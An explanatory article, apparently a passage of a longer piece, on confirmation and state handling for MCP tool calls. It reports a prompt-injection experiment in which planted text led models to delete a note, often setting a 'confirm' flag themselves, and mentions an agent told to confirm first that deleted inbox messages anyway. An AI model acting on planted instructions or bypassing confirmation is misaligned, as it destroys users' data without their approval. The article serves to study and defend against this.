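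The program that flagged the tools is a weaker point. The researchers listed every tool in 40 of the repositories and found 319 destructive ones. The program had flagged only 54 of these and missed the other 83%, including many that it never recognised as tools. The 90% estimate corrects for the missed tools. Among the flagged tools alone, about 75% had no server-side confirmation under one of the paper's weightings. The program treated confirmation code as one sign of danger, so it found tools with confirmation more easily. The correction goes in a sensible direction, but it rests on 40 repositories. Leaving out any one of the 17 repositories with missed tools keeps the estimate between 87% and 91%, so no single project accounts for it.

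Only 36 of the 1,000 repositories in this sample mention elicitation, and 19 use it by default to ask the user before a destructive action, covering 168 tools in total. If the host cannot relay the question, 38 of these tools block the action, 30 carry it out anyway, and 100 fall back to a flag that the model can set. More than three-quarters of the 168 tools can therefore act without an answer from the user.

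### What hosts do by default

Yao and colleagues examined 41 popular open-source hosts, of which 25 were applications and 16 were software development kits (SDKs), which are libraries for building agents. An AI coding agent traced what happens in each host's code when a model calls an ordinary MCP tool under default settings. A second agent from another company independently traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for each.

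Seven hosts prompt the user before ordinary calls. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, uses the tool's annotations to decide whether to prompt, and Qwen Code uses a language model. The other 32 have no approval step by default. These are all 16 SDKs and 16 of the 25 applications, including Cline, n8n and OpenHands. A few have narrower checks that miss an ordinary deletion. LobeHub, for instance, prompts only for blacklisted commands and for paths to files that hold credentials.

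On 39 of the 41 hosts, annotating a tool as destructive changed nothing on the path that the researchers traced. Some of these hosts prompted the user whether or not the tool was annotated, and the others didn't prompt in either case.

Counting SDKs alongside finished applications is a little unfair, because an SDK's developers expect whoever uses it to add an approval step. Twelve of the 16 SDKs provide an option or a hook for this, but a developer who follows the shortest documented example gets an agent that runs tool calls without asking anyone. The figures for the 25 applications are a better guide to what users encounter.

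Majeed and colleagues found similar results in a larger study, with a blocking approval step in 638 of 1,714 client applications (37.2%). They counted an application only if its code clearly showed that a tool call waits for the user's decision. They classified the applications with GPT-5 mini, whose labels matched hand labels in 98.3% of cases across all the features they studied. A fifth of the applications had neither an approval step nor a list that restricts which tools are switched on.

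Majeed and colleagues checked whether an approval step exists in the code, while Yao and colleagues checked whether it runs by default. Majeed and colleagues cite the desktop assistant 5ire as an application that asks before each call, but Yao and colleagues list it as having no approval step by default. The software may have changed between the two studies, or the prompt may exist but be switched off. Even so, 8 of the 25 applications (32%) ask by a fixed rule by default, which is close to 37.2%.

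### Combining the two sides

A missing check in either the host or the tool does no harm if the other requires a person's approval. Yao and colleagues therefore paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and determined whether a person would have to approve the call. Approval is always required when the host prompts for it. Otherwise, the result depends on the tool's tier and on whether the host relays elicitation requests.

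Among the 25 applications, 60.7% of pairs had no enforced approval. This share depends almost entirely on the hosts. Sixteen of the 25 applications (64%) have no approval step, and the servers' questions and refusals together lower the share only from 64% to 60.7%. Among all 41 hosts, 74.9% of pairs had no enforced approval.

These are shares of combinations, not of users or calls, so each application has the same weight however many people use it. The researchers chose popular projects instead of drawing a random sample, and the result depends on which applications they include. When they added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, the unapproved share fell from 60.7% to 47.5%. That drop implies that almost no combination with those seven counted as unapproved, but the researchers classified them from documentation because they could not read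 the code. The study also assumes default settings, although some users turn approval on and others choose "always allow".

The researchers then calculated what would happen to the 25 applications if one side changed its behaviour:

| Change | Destructive, runs unapproved | Destructive, server refuses | Flagged but harmless, user is asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
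| every host prompts unless a tool's annotations call it safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| every destructive tool fails closed | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Universal support for elicitation would achieve little, because so few servers send elicitation requests. It would help much more if hosts prompted by default for every tool except those annotated as "read-only" or "not destructive", including tools with no annotations. The 5.4% that would still run without a prompt are destructive tools annotated as safe. Some of these annotations may have been written in good faith, as can happen with tools that send email or make payments. Including the tools that the program failed to flag raises the share to at least 10.6% across all hosts.

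Users would also have to answer more prompts. Among tools that the program flagged but the models judged not destructive, the share of pairs in which the host or server asks the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. The full increase in prompts could be larger, because this figure covers only flagged tools. `list_notes` without annotations would trigger a prompt too, and most of the local tools in Afsar's random sample had no annotations. Server authors could remove many of these prompts by annotating their read-only tools, if the host has reason to trust those annotations.

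If every destructive tool failed closed instead, nothing would run unapproved, but servers would refuse in 71.0% of pairs. Users who needed the tool would probably look for another that didn't refuse.

### Why a flag that the model sets is not approval

Many server authors add an argument such as `confirm` to a dangerous tool. The first call fails with a message that the caller must set `confirm` to true, and the second succeeds:

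```
delete_note("old draft")                  → refused: set confirm=true to delete
delete_note("old draft", confirm=true)    → "Deleted."
```

When a tool requires a second call to confirm the first, the model writes both calls and no person needs to see either, even though the code looks like a confirmation dialogue. The same is true if the server returns a preview with a token and the model sends the token back. Telling the model to ask first doesn't guarantee that it will. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", and it began deleting messages from a real inbox anyway.

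Yao and colleagues tested this with their own small notes server, whose `delete_note` tool removed entries from a list in memory. One version had only a destructive annotation, another required a `confirm` flag, and a third asked the user through elicitation and refused to delete if it couldn't get approval. They first gave several hosts a harmless task, deleting a note called "old draft". On the annotated server, the coding agent opencode and four SDKs deleted it without asking the user. On the second server, the model supplied the `confirm` flag itself. Crush and Codex CLI showed an approval dialogue before any call reached the server. When Codex CLI ran with no user present, it refused the call.

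In the next runs, the list of notes also contained a planted instruction to delete a second note, "tax records 2025". The researchers worded it in four ways, one of which was a note in the owner's name that said "I already confirmed". Each of five low-cost models ran 80 times in each of three conditions, spread evenly over the four SDKs. These are the numbers of injected deletions that succeeded:

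| Model | Annotation only | Flag, not mentioned in the planted text | Flag, mentioned there | Total of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80 | 58 | 77 | 215 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 49 | 51 | 53 | 153 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 43 | 17 | 41 | 101 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the five models carried out the injected deletion, in 479 of their 960 runs. Their rates ranged from 4% for Gemma to 90% for GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. The choice of SDK made little difference, with between 105 and 126 deletions in 240 runs on each. The results don't measure the rate for frontier models, because all five models are cheap ones, or the rate in ordinary use, because every run contained an attack.

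When the tool had only an annotation, all 180 attempted deletions succeeded. The `confirm` flag stopped some attempts when the planted text didn't mention it, but 127 of 169 still succeeded because the model set the flag itself. DeepSeek's model followed none of the planted instructions, but when the user had asked for a deletion, it passed `confirm=true` on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had asked for anything.

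### Whether people read the prompts

Yao and colleagues counted whether a person has to decide, not whether the person pays attention. Security researchers have long doubted that people do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites work from 2012 showing that few users paid attention to or understood the permission screens they saw when installing software. It adds a problem specific to agents, that the action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it. Bruno Lemos's clean-up was such a case.

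Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve prompts without reading them after seeing many similar ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That number alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because if one prompt in 100 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99%. A better measure is how many dangerous requests people catch, which Anthropic also tested. According to the software blog Hyrax, testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a model trained to spot risky commands, blocked 937 (89%).

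Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with the classifier by default on several of its plans in August 2026. The company has an interest in agents that run without interruption, but the fall from 17% to 5% fits other evidence. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed reviewers of agent-written code. Among those whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% became more lenient and 35% stricter. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when short of time.

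Some users turn off approval prompts. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script will do.

Fatigue isn't the whole explanation. Yan asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action approved 96 of the 238 actions beyond the task (40.3%), even though the session lasted only about 11 minutes. Of these 34 participants, 12 approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet. Another group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw an average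 of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved a larger share (66.8%) of the actions beyond the task that they were asked about.

Some of those approvals were probably reasonable, since most participants were happy for the agent to call the airport about a flight. No real files were at risk, and not everyone in the second group was assigned at random. Still, the result casts some doubt on the idea that fewer prompts alone will make people more careful. The second group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions one at a time.

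A prompt's content may matter as much as how often it appears. Hyrax reports that users approve 97% of prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. A plan shows what the agent intends to do overall, which is easier to judge than one command. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether the user could recover from an action.

### Host or server

One argument for having the host ask for confirmation is that it sits between the model and every server. It has the whole conversation, and its developers can add one approval step that covers thousands of tools. It can also protect the user against a dishonest server, which is unlikely to ask permission before doing something wrong. Yao and colleagues' calculation supports this view, because a new default in the hosts closes most of the gap, and no change to the servers closes nearly as much without mass refusals.

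The objection is that a host often lacks the facts a person needs to judge the call. It can show the model's request to call `drop_database` with the argument `orders_test`, but not that the database holds 41,200 rows or that its last backup is three months old. With a general tool such as `run_sql`, the host must either interpret the commands itself or ask about every one, even a `SELECT`, and users who are asked every time learn to approve without reading.

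The main argument for having the server ask for confirmation is that it can let a `SELECT` through, stop a `DELETE`, and include in the question the number of rows affected. A developer who knows that a tool can destroy a customer's records also has some duty not to leave confirmation to whichever host connects.

But a person sees the question only if the host relays it, and 26 of the 32 hosts without an approval step don't relay it by default. A few servers avoid this by asking through a separate channel that works with any host, such as an approval page on the web. Requiring confirmation for individual tools also leaves gaps. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another path after a refusal, so a model that cannot get `drop_database` approved may try `run_sql`, perhaps on a different server.

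The host is the better place for the basic safeguard because it is the only component that every call has to pass through. Servers can add to it when they have information the host lacks, and a server whose mistakes can't be repaired should refuse a call if it cannot get an answer from the user. However, the server cannot detect whether the user has already approved the call in the host. Yao and colleagues propose letting hosts declare that they get human approval, so that servers would fail closed only where the user had not been asked. Across all 41 hosts, if every tool failed closed, tools would refuse in 79.4% of pairs, including 14.4% of pairs in which the user would already have approved the call in the host. The declaration would let those approved calls run, leaving refusals in 65.0% of pairs until more hosts ask for approval.

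## Where state is kept between calls

A person who approves deleting `orders_test` approves deleting the database as the prompt described it, with 41,200 rows. If a colleague adds 300 orders while the prompt is on the screen, the server deletes those too. The fingerprint in `requestState` doesn't catch the change because it covers the call's arguments, not the database's contents.

### Three kinds of state

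State is information that lasts from one call to the next. Protocol state is what the client and server store about their connection, such as the version of MCP it uses. Application state is what a server's code keeps between calls, such as a half-filled shopping cart or an unsaved draft. Environment state is the condition of the outside world, including files, database records and the branches of a code repository. A server's developer controls the application state, but other people, scheduled jobs and other agents can change the environment.

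The model knows about the environment only from text in the conversation. If `list_notes` returns two notes and somebody deletes one a second later, the conversation still shows both. Even a file the model has just read may be out of date, because the host can supply an old copy. Since July 2026, the result of reading a resource has included a `ttlMs` value, as lists of tools do, and the host may reuse the result until that time runs out.

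The reply may also misreport what happened. Microsoft's 2025 survey *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* used a test program to call tools on running servers and collected 5,983 results that had no error flag. GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 of them (59%) described an error in their text. Many of the servers required a login that the program lacked, so errors were probably more common than in ordinary use. A model may well detect the error from the text, but a host that relies on the flag will record an unflagged failed write as a success.

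### One edit, with and without a session

Earlier versions of MCP required a client to start with a handshake. Each server's developer decided whether the server would also open a session, according to *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaswani, 2026). A remote server that opened one issued a session identifier, which the client repeated in a header of every later request. The server used the identifier to look up stored state, so the tools' arguments did not have to refer to that state.

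Suppose the notes server lets an agent open a note as a draft and then save new text. With a session, the edit looks like this:

```
initialize                                       → session 1868a90c
open_draft("n18")           in session 1868a90c  → "Opened Shopping, April."
save_draft("milk, bread")   in session 1868a90c  → "Saved."
```

The call to `save_draft` names no note. The server finds the right one through the session. The revision of 28 July 2026 removed both the handshake and the session, so the server now returns a handle, an identifier that the model passes back in later calls:

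```
open_draft("n18")                                → draft_id "d_9f2c"
save_draft("d_9f2c", "milk, bread")              → "Saved Shopping, April."
```

The second call is complete in itself, because it carries the handle and, in `_meta`, what the client used to send in the handshake:

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "save_draft",
              "arguments": { "draft_id": "d_9f2c",
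                             "text": "milk, bread" },
              "_meta": { … } } }
```

MCP has no special type for handles. It treats `d_9f2c` as an ordinary string, and server developers can design handles however they like. Some stored values don't need a handle. Madabhushi (2026), in *MCP sessions are gone. Where should your state live?*, gives the example of a tool that selects an environment, such as production or staging, for a later call that reads its logs. The environment should instead be an argument of the log-reading tool. A draft does need a handle, because it can hold unsaved text across several calls.

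The maintainers removed sessions because developers could not tell how long one would last. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, the proposal behind the change, reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, so `save_draft` would have found no open draft. Most desktop applications opened one session at launch and used it for every conversation. If the server kept one open draft per session, two conversations could collide:

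```
conversation A:  open_draft("n18")
conversation B:  open_draft("n17")
conversation A:  save_draft("milk, bread")       → overwrites n17
```

With handles, conversation A's second call names its own draft, and the order of the calls no longer matters.

### What the change makes easier

A busy service runs several copies of its server, called instances, behind a load balancer that distributes requests among them. Suppose one of *n* instances holds a session in memory and the load balancer picks an instance at random for each request. The chance that the next *k* requests all reach that instance is (1/*n*)^*k*. With two instances and five requests, that is 1/32, or about 3%. Operators therefore had to send each client back to the same instance or give all instances a shared session store.

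According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, the new revision lets any instance answer any request "without needing shared storage". That is true of the protocol's own state, but the instances still need a shared database for the drafts. Otherwise, only one of them will be able to look up `d_9f2c`.

Handles also give an agent more control over what it shares. Alexander describes a main agent whose helpers, called subagents, are shopping for a single order. They need to share one cart but use separate browsers, and no arrangement of sessions could provide both. With handles, the main agent can create one cart and pass its handle to all the subagents, while each opens its own browser. The handles also stay in the saved conversation, so the user can resume the work another day if the server still has the state.

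A further gain is that a call shows what it will affect. Madabhushi points out that a session-based `checkout()` takes no arguments, so neither an approval prompt nor a log shows which cart the agent is about to buy. `checkout("cart_456")` identifies the cart, but a prompt that displays only this handle is little help to somebody who doesn't know what the cart contains. In the PocketOS accident, the request identified the disk, but the identifier didn't show that the disk held live data.

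Few developers had to change their code. Alexander used a language model to classify 1,000 randomly chosen open-source servers. In 90.0% of them, the session identifier did not appear in the developer's own code, and another 6.3% contained only standard set-up code for it. Only 2.5% stored application state under the identifier, and 1.2% used it for routing or login. These figures don't measure how many servers keep state, because local servers never had session identifiers. A local server can keep state in its process's memory, and Alexander says such servers are the most common stateful ones. The protocol now forbids servers from treating a process as a conversation, but the old code still runs, and two conversations that share a process can still interfere with each other's state.

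### What the server has to check

When `save_draft` receives a handle, the server must establish that the draft belongs to the caller and has not expired. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* states that servers MUST NOT accept possession of a handle as proof of identity. It recommends storing each item under both the user's identity, taken from the verified login, and the handle:

```python
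draft = drafts.get((user_id, draft_id))   # user_id comes from the login
if draft is None:
    return tool_error("Draft not found or unavailable.")
if draft.expires_at <= now():
    return tool_error("This draft has expired. Open the note again.")
```

Madabhushi recommends that an error not reveal whether another user's item exists, while Alexander wants expired handles to produce a clear message so that the model can create a new one. This code does both by checking ownership before expiry, so only the owner can see the message that a handle has expired.

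A server without logins can use only the handle to decide whether a caller may access stored state. Alexander recommends that such a server generate handles with at least 128 random bits and limit their lifetime. At a billion guesses a second, trying half of the 2¹²⁸ possibilities would take about 5 × 10²¹ years. Random handles also protect against copying errors by the model. If a model writes `n71` instead of `n17`, it may refer to the wrong note, but a miscopied random handle almost certainly matches nothing.

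An attacker is more likely to read a handle than to guess it, because handles appear in chat logs and in the text that agents pass to each other. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that prompt injection can expose a handle or plant one. A stolen handle is dangerous on a server that skips the ownership check, but this danger isn't entirely new. Alexander notes that the session manager in MCP's Python library accepted a session identifier without checking that the same user had created it. The ownership check doesn't help when planted text leads the user's agent to misuse the user's handle, because the request comes from the handle's owner.

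The server also can't detect when the model passes a valid handle for the wrong object. For example, a user may have one cart for birthday gifts and another for office supplies. Madabhushi suggests providing a tool that lists the carts by name and including the name of the changed cart in each reply. That works well for adding an item, since the user can remove it again. But the reply to `checkout` arrives after the charge, so the server should first ask the user to confirm the cart's name and total. Madabhushi also suggests listing the user's other open carts in error messages, but after a failed `checkout` this could lead the model to buy the wrong cart.

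Developers also have to decide when to delete unused state. *MCP in production* (Kearns, 2026) points out that there is no end of session to trigger the clean-up. A host may lose the handle when it summarises a long conversation, leaving a draft that the model can no longer refer to. Alexander recommends stating the lifetime in the tool's description, for example "baskets expire after 24h idle", because the model can read it there.

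### Work that continues after the reply

Some operations take too long for a single request and reply. Suppose `purge_notes` erases 5,000 old notes and takes ten minutes. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks Extension*, an optional addition to the protocol, the server can answer immediately with a handle for the unfinished work:

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 9, "result": {
    "resultType": "task",
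    "taskId": "786512e2-9e0d-44bd-8f29-789f320fe840",
    "status": "working",
    "ttlMs": 3600000,
    "pollIntervalMs": 5000, … } }
```

The server may do this only if the client has declared support for tasks. The client then sends `tasks/get` with the task's identifier about every five seconds until the status is final. If the host has saved the identifier, it can resume polling after a crash. On every request, the server must check that the caller is allowed to access the task.

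| Status | What it means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `working` | the work is in progress | how much the server has done |
| `input_required` | the server needs an answer, such as a confirmation | how much the server has done |
| `completed` | the call has returned a result | whether the tool succeeded, because the result may have `isError` set to true |
| `failed` | a protocol error occurred, or the task outlived its `ttlMs` | whether part of the work took effect |
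| `cancelled` | the work stopped before it was complete | how much the server did first |

The last three are final. A host that reports every `completed` task as a success will therefore sometimes be wrong.

Cancelling a task does not undo changes it has already made. The server must acknowledge `tasks/cancel` but does not have to stop, and the task may still end as `completed`. If the server stops after erasing 2,000 notes, those notes remain erased. The task's status is then `cancelled`, with an optional message that might not include the number of notes erased.

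The extension also allows a client to forget a task as soon as it sends the cancellation. This is reasonable for a slow calculation whose result nobody wants any more. But after cancelling a deletion, a host should keep polling until the status is final and then check which notes are left.

### A note that changes between reading and writing

A handle or identifier tells the server which note to change, but not whether the note is still as the agent last read it. Suppose the April shopping list contains only milk. The user asks the agent to add bread, and meanwhile somebody else in the household adds eggs from a phone:

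```
agent:   read_note("n18")                        → "milk" (version 7)
phone:   adds eggs                               → "milk, eggs" (version 8)
agent:   replace_note("n18", "milk, bread")      → "Saved."
```

The eggs have disappeared. Every call was valid and the agent chose the right note, but it worked from a stale read, one that no longer matched the note. Programmers call the result a lost update.

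A version check prevents it. The server increases a number each time the note changes, and the agent includes in its write the number it last read:

```
replace_note("n18", "milk, bread", expected_version=7)
                                → error: the note is now at version 8
read_note("n18")                → "milk, eggs" (version 8)
replace_note("n18", "milk, eggs, bread", expected_version=8)
                                → "Saved as version 9."
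```

The server has to compare the versions and write the text in one indivisible step, or another change could slip in between. A database can do this with a single command:

```sql
UPDATE notes SET text = 'milk, bread', version = version + 1
WHERE id = 'n18' AND version = 7;
```

If the note has reached version 8, the command changes no rows, and the server returns an error. HTTP offers a similar check through its `If-Match` header. MCP has no standard field for this in a tool call, so the server's author has to add an argument for it, preferably to `delete_note` as well.

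The check matters more the longer an agent waits between reading and writing. If other people change a note at random, *λ* times an hour on average, the chance of at least one change within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*λt*). With two changes an hour, an agent that writes 30 seconds after reading has a 1.7% chance of working from an old version. If the call waits an hour for somebody's approval, the chance rises to 86%.

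The protection fails if some other program, such as the phone application, changes notes without increasing the version number. A model can also defeat it by fetching the new number and sending its old text again. The check covers only the note named in the call. For example, an agent may delete `n17` because `n18` contains a copy, without knowing that somebody has just deleted `n18`. The version of `n17` is unchanged, so the server erases the only copy left.

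For `drop_database`, the server could store the database's version in `requestState` when it asks for confirmation, and refuse to delete the database if it has changed by the time the answer arrives. On a busy database, this would block every deletion, so the tool's author would have to decide which changes matter.

### Two tools with different current branches

Two tools can also disagree even when both have current information. Microsoft illustrates this with Magentic-One, its system of cooperating agents. One of its agents browses the web and another types commands in a terminal, so adding GitHub's MCP server gives the system a third way to work on the same code repository. Git keeps parallel versions of a project, called branches, and Microsoft notes that switching branches in the browser doesn't switch them in the terminal.

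Suppose the browsing agent switches to a branch called `cleanup`, and the terminal agent then deletes some old files and uploads the change. The terminal agent works on its own copy of the repository, which is still on `main`, the branch that the company's live software uses, so the deletion goes to `main`. Git's own version check normally blocks an upload if the branch has gained changes that the local copy lacks. Here the local copy is up to date, so Git accepts the deletion.

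Microsoft uses the branch mismatch as an illustration and does not measure how often it happens. As with the hidden session, the remedy is for each write to name the repository and branch instead of relying on the current ones. However, a terminal command that omits the branch is still valid, and GitHub's MCP server is not involved when the agent uses the terminal. The best place to check the branch before the command runs is therefore the host, or the program that coordinates the agents.

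## Lost replies, retries and half-finished workflows

Suppose an agent asks an MCP server to pay a supplier 80 euros and gets no reply. The request may have been lost on its way to the server, the server may still be processing it, or the payment may have gone through and only the reply was lost. Even if the supplier and amount were right, the outcome is unknown because the agent has no reliable evidence of whether the payment took effect.

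### Four responses to a missing reply

The caller can send the payment again, assume that it succeeded, ask for a refund, or wait. As an illustration, suppose an agent pays 1,000 invoices and 10 replies go missing. Five of those 10 payments went through and five did not, but the agent has no way to tell them apart, so it treats all 10 alike:

| Response | The five that went through | The five that did not | Result |
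|---|---|---|---|
| retry | two payments each | one payment each | 5 duplicates |
| assume success | one payment each | no payment | 5 unpaid invoices |
| refund | a payment and a refund | a refund only | 5 refunds for payments never made |
| wait | one payment each | no payment yet | 10 open cases |

Refunding also leaves all 10 invoices unpaid. Waiting creates no new error, but the suppliers may not wait as long as the agent does.

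If the agent knew the share *q* of lost replies that belong to completed payments, it could choose the response with the lower average cost. Retrying costs *qd* per lost reply, where *d* is the cost of a duplicate payment. Assuming success costs (1 − *q*)*m*, where *m* is the cost of an unpaid invoice. With *q* = 0.5, a duplicate of 80 euros and a late fee of 15 euros, retrying costs 40 euros and assuming success costs 7.50. Retrying would cost less for an insurance premium if the policy lapses without payment. With either choice, the agent still doesn't know which five suppliers it should contact.

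### Timeouts in MCP

The Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) advises clients to set a time limit for every request and, when it passes, to cancel the request and stop waiting. If the request was for a payment, the server may already have sent the money, and cancelling doesn't return it. The same page advises clients to ignore any reply that arrives after the cancellation, although that reply might show whether the payment went through.

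With a remote server, the late reply may never come. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, a client cancels a request by closing the connection on which it expects the reply. The server must treat a closed connection as a cancellation and must not send anything more for that request. A connection lost when a user's train enters a tunnel therefore looks the same to the server as a deliberate cancellation. The server should then stop work as soon as practical, which could be after it has charged a card but before it has recorded the order.

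Earlier revisions let clients reconnect and collect a reply they had missed, but the July 2026 revision removed this feature. If the connection breaks during a request, clients "MUST re-issue it as a new request with a new request ...", according to the Model Context Protocol list of changes. Read literally, this requires a client to repeat every lost call, including payments. It more plausibly means that a client that decides to retry must use a new ID. Either way, no standard field links the second payment request to the first.

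### Recording events and observations separately

Trofimov and Novikov analyse such cases with a model that keeps what happened in the world apart from what the caller observed. Four kinds of entry are enough to describe the payment:

- `attempt(a, pay)`: the agent makes attempt *a* at the operation `pay`.
- `externalize(a, e)`: attempt *a* has the effect *e* in the outside world.
- `observe(a, s)`: the caller's evidence about attempt *a* is *s*, which can be confirmed, failed or unknown.
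- `cmp(c, a)`: the agent takes action *c* to compensate for attempt *a*, for example with a refund.

A retry that pays twice then looks like this:

```
attempt(a1, pay)
externalize(a1, e1)       the money moves
observe(a1, unknown)      the reply disappears
attempt(a2, pay)          the agent tries again
externalize(a2, e2)       the money moves again
```

In the model, `a1` and `a2` are two attempts at one logical operation, but MCP's request numbers do not link them. Trofimov and Novikov call the result a duplicated effect. It is one of eight anomalies, or patterns of effects that can leave the world inconsistent with what the agent was trying to do. To prevent it, the server needs a way to recognise both attempts as the same payment.

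Two other anomalies begin with the same missing reply. A missing effect occurs when the agent assumes success and marks an order as complete, although the payment never happened. To prevent this, the agent needs a reliable way to learn the outcome, such as a status query. An orphaned compensation occurs when the agent requests a refund without knowing whether there is a payment to refund. Under the model, this is an error even if the payment turns out to have gone through, because the agent acted without knowing. A refund tool can prevent this error by looking up the payment and issuing a refund only if it finds one.

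Lost replies, retries and half-finished workflows can all leave an agent unsure whether an action took effect. While the outcome is unknown, the agent can repeat the action, carry on as if it had worked, or try to reverse it. If the action was a payment, the agent can also ask a person or check again without affecting the payment. Databases have the same problem, but usually only briefly, because the participating systems run a recovery procedure that settles the outcome. An outside tool has no such procedure unless its developer has provided one.

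### A trip that exceeds its budget

A workflow, meaning a series of operations with a common purpose, can fail even when every reply arrives. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent has 1,500 euros for a trip. To save time, it books a flight for 900 euros and a hotel for 700 euros at the same time. Each price is within the budget and both calls succeed, but the total is 1,600 euros. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel. The flight is non-refundable, so the user loses 900 euros.

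The loss depends on the order of the calls. If the hotel can be cancelled free of charge, the possibilities are:

| What the agent does | What it finds | Loss if it abandons the trip |
|---|---|---|
| books both at once | the total is 1,600 | 900 |
| books the flight, then checks hotels | 600 is left and the hotel costs 700 | 900 |
| books the hotel, then checks flights | 800 is left and the flight costs 900 | 0 |
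| checks both prices, then books | the total would be 1,600 | 0 |

Booking the refundable part first is a good rule, but the agent can follow it only if it knows which part is refundable. Checking prices first requires tools that quote a price without booking, and the price may rise before the agent books. An airline can prevent this by offering a hold, which keeps a seat at a fixed price until a stated time.

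Abandoning the trip was also questionable. Once the flight was booked, giving up meant spending 900 euros without getting a trip, while continuing would have cost 100 euros too much. The agent could have looked for a hotel at 600 euros or less, or asked the user for another 100.

The flight is an example of uncompensated residue, an effect that survives after the agent abandons the workflow. Premature externalization, one of two related anomalies, occurs, for example, when an agent sends a job offer before the manager has approved it and the manager then says no. A tool that saved the letter as a draft until the manager decided would prevent this. Acting early isn't always a mistake, though, since an agent negotiating a price can't learn the other side's reaction without making an offer.

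Contaminated speculation can occur when an agent pursues two plans in parallel. For example, the agent reserves a meeting room under one plan, then relies on that reservation to send invitations naming the room under the other. If it chooses the second plan and cancels everything done under the first, the guests have invitations to a room that is no longer booked. To prevent this, the agent's software would have to record that the invitations depend on the reservation and delay sending them until the reservation is final.

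### Effects that meet other people's actions

The last two anomalies involve somebody outside the workflow. In a conflicting externalization, two coding agents start from the same version of a shared file and publish incompatible changes without seeing each other's work. The change that survives may depend on which agent publishes last. If the service that stores the file offers the version check described earlier, that check would reject the later change.

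Some effects don't conflict because their order makes no difference. Two deposits of 10 euros add up to 20 whichever comes first, although repeating one of them would be wrong. Deleting a note is safe to repeat, but the result depends on whether it happens before or after somebody else copies the note. A client therefore can't infer from a label about repetition whether order matters.

In a phantom compensation, an agent successfully cancels its own action after somebody has reacted to it. For example, an agent sends an order to a supplier, the supplier buys materials, and the agent then withdraws the order, leaving the supplier with the materials. The only dependable protection is to control who can see an action before it is final.

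Trofimov and Novikov conjecture, but do not claim to have proved, that every loss of control their model can represent falls into one of the three families. The model leaves out attacks, tools whose declared properties are false, and planning errors such as booking a hotel in the wrong city. It therefore does not cover most of the accidents described earlier, including the PocketOS deletion.

### Four limits on what a caller can guarantee

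Trofimov and Novikov describe four limits on how well software on the agent's side can prevent the eight anomalies when tools offer only calls and replies. They derive the limits from their definitions and leave formal proofs to future work.

One limit concerns unknown outcomes. The tool must offer some way to establish what happened, such as a status query, a lasting receipt, or a repeat call that returns the original result. Without one, no caller can both finish the workflow and be sure of avoiding an error. The natural objection is that the agent could simply look at the list of payments and pay again only if the payment isn't there. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proved that this fails when a request can be delayed. The proof compares two situations after a timeout:

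1. In one, the request never reached the service. In the other, it is still on its way and will take effect after a delay *δ*.
2. Until then, the list of payments looks the same in both situations. If the list itself lags by a time *λ*, it looks the same until *δ* + *λ*.
3. If the request never arrived, the agent can complete the task only by paying again. An agent that always completes it within a time *T* must therefore pay again by then.
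4. If *δ* is greater than *T* + *λ*, the agent has the same evidence in the other situation, so it pays again there too. The delayed request then takes effect as well.

For example, an agent that retries a delayed payment and always finishes within 60 seconds will pay twice if the original request takes effect after 90. *RetryBench* (2026) describes the same difficulty when a lookup finds nothing, because the action may have failed, still be running, or have finished without becoming visible. If the agent knew the maximum delay, it could solve the problem by waiting that long and then checking, but according to Li, few services document one.

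Conflicts between irreversible actions are another limit. Suppose one agent emails a customer to promise a refund while another emails the same customer to refuse it. Nobody can unsend either email. A third email may repair the damage, but no general procedure can work out what it should say. The agents' developers can only prevent the conflict, for example by routing both agents' emails through one queue that checks for contradictions.

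A caller also cannot undo other people's reactions, as with the supplier's materials. And it cannot make several irreversible actions on different services all-or-nothing. Suppose the hotel is non-refundable too, and the agent has checked that both prices fit the budget:

```
book_flight()     → "Booked."
                    the agent's program crashes, or the last room sells
book_hotel()      → never runs, or fails
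```

Suppose an agent books a nonrefundable flight and then fails to book the hotel. It can't treat the trip as booked without a hotel, and if it gives up, the traveler is left with a flight they can't return. Booking the hotel first could leave them with a hotel and no flight instead. Sending both calls at once doesn't help, because one may still fail.

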